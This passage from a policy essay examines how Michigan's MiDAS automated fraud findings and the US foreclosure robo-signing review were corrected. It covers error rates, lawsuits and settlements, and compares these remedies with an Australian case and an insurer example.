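In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of fraud automatically. The program compared the earnings claimants reported with those their employers reported. It could spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, so someone who lost a job halfway through the quarter could appear to have worked while claiming benefits.

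When the figures differed, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant did not reply in time, it could issue a finding of fraud without staff looking at the case. The claimant then had to repay the benefit, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount and interest. The state collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

Lawyers who represented claimants saw the same problem in repeated appeals. A group of claimants and the auto workers' union sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated findings of fraud that year. The agency had already begun reviewing the old cases by the time it settled the lawsuit in early 2017, and the settlement required it to finish.

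The agency's staff reviewed the cases themselves and asked whether the evidence supported a finding of fraud. A claimant whom they cleared could still owe the original benefit if the agency had overpaid it by mistake. The well-known 93% error rate comes from an early part of this review, in which the agency reversed 20,965 of 22,427 automated findings. Its reported figures for the whole review were lower:

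| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | About 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | About 44% |

The error rate was half as high when staff were involved, but human involvement may not be the reason, because staff may have received a different mixture of cases from the computer. For example, they may have received cases in which the claimant had replied, and those files would have contained more evidence.

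Suppose staff never rejected a correct accusation. The share of wrong accusations they must have caught to end up with 44% wrong findings depends on how many were wrong before they became involved:

| Accusations wrong before staff became involved | Share of wrong accusations staff must have caught |
|---|---|
| 85% | 86% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 44% | None |

The result could therefore be the same whether the reviewers were excellent or caught nothing. "Some human involvement" is also vague. It could mean that an investigator spoke to both sides or that a clerk handled one step of the case. The people who reviewed the findings in 2017 may also have been less willing to reverse a colleague's decision than a computer's, in which case 44% would be too low.

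Human involvement was not an adequate safeguard, because the review reversed 44% of the 22,589 findings that involved staff, or almost 10,000. If the agency had answered criticism of MiDAS by sending every case through the same human process, it could have continued to accuse thousands of people wrongly. The review examined only people the agency had accused, so it can't show how much fraud MiDAS or the staff missed.

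The agency refunded about $21 million, but the refunds didn't compensate people for what happened to them while they were without the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, claimants sought damages from the state, which argued that they had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit started when the state took their property, not when it sent them notice of the fraud finding. That distinction matters when a program sends notices to accounts that people no longer open.

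In 2022 the same court ruled 4–3 that the claimants could seek damages for a breach of their right to due process under Michigan's constitution. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, and a judge gave final approval in 2024, more than eight years after the agency stopped the automated findings.

### Unread foreclosure papers in the United States

In the US mortgage cases, people signed every document. Many American courts require a lender that wants to repossess a home to file a sworn statement from someone who knows the facts of the loan. After the housing crash, homeowners' lawyers questioned some of the employees who signed these statements and learned that they hadn't read the files. One of them, Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute in a full-time job. The practice became known as robo-signing.

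In April 2011 federal banking regulators ordered 14 mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures, to hire independent consultants. In the Independent Foreclosure Review, the consultants had to examine foreclosures from 2009 and 2010 and identify borrowers who had suffered financial injury because of a servicer's error. Robo-signing alone would not normally meet that test. If a borrower was a year behind on payments, the servicer could usually argue that an honest statement would have led to the same foreclosure.

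The consultants sampled files, and about 4.4 million borrowers could also ask for a review of their own case. Roughly 500,000 of them, or one in nine, did. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2012 that the letter and the request form were too hard for the average American adult to read.

In January 2013 regulators abandoned the review for most of the servicers. The consultants' work cost close to $2 billion, and borrowers were still waiting for their first payments. GAO's report that spring identified several reasons for the failure:

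- The reviews were complicated. Consultants had to check fees, loan modifications, bankruptcy protections and the foreclosure law of each state.
- The regulators' guidance was too broad, so consultants could apply different standards to similar borrowers.
- The regulators did too little to check that the consultants were working consistently. The consultants also used different sampling methods, which made it hard to compare the servicers' error rates.

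These are mostly faults of planning. If regulators had first given all the consultants the same few hundred files, they could have seen where the answers differed and clarified the guidance before the rest were reviewed. GAO's findings don't show that individual review was impossible, though it would have been expensive however well it was planned.

Critics in Congress and consumer groups also objected that the servicers had chosen and paid the consultants who judged them. The insurer in the refusals example would have the same problem if the firm it hired to review the 2,000 refusals hoped to get more work from it.

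The regulators replaced the review with a settlement that eventually covered 15 servicers, which agreed to pay about $3.9 billion in cash and provide about $6 billion in other help to borrowers. The cash went to nearly everyone the review had covered, whether or not they had requested a review. Payments averaged just under $900 and ranged from $300 to $125,000.

The amount each borrower received depended on categories that the servicers drew from their own records, such as whether the borrower had lost the home. It seldom depended on whether an error had caused the loss. Two borrowers in the same category would get the same cheque even if the servicer had handled one foreclosure correctly and badly mishandled the other. Borrowers could accept the money and still sue, but they would have to prove their case without the review finding they had been promised.

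### What each programme repaired

| | Australia | Michigan | US foreclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed | The department that made the error | The agency that made the error | Consultants hired by the servicers |
| Test | Would an official probably have kept the payment going? | Did the evidence support fraud? | Did an error cause financial injury? |
| If the evidence was unclear | The person could send more, but otherwise received nothing | The finding of fraud could not stand | The settlement paid by category instead |
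| What people received | About four weeks' benefit | A cleared name and a refund | Usually a small payment without a finding |
| What remained | 313 people without compensation, and most further losses | Harm during the years without the money, partly covered by *Bauserman* | No individual answer for most borrowers |

Michigan came closest to giving people the decision they should have had, because its staff withdrew fraud findings that the evidence did not support. This was easier in Michigan than in Australia because a finding of fraud needs proof, so an empty file helps the claimant. The Australian reviewers were imagining how an official would have exercised discretion, and an empty file hurt the claimant because it gave the reviewers no basis for a different decision.

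The mortgage settlement avoided both problems by not trying to decide each borrower's case. The cash reached people who had lost nothing and was far too little for some who had lost a home. The insurer's payments would have similar flaws if it paid its 2,000 customers in proportion to their chances, which would give each of them $24. The settlement also reached borrowers who would never have filled in a form, which neither the original review nor Australia's new invitations could do.

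The foreclosure review collapsed, but that is weak evidence against reading the insurer's 2,000 files. The foreclosure consultants worked for different companies, under different state laws, and faced hundreds of thousands of requests, while the insurer has one set of policies and about 1,000 hours of reading. Michigan's agency finished reviewing more than 60,000 cases. The Australian case is a closer warning. The department had only 964 people to consider, but it took about 21 months after the first legal warning to begin contacting them, and almost half that time to stop the cancellations.
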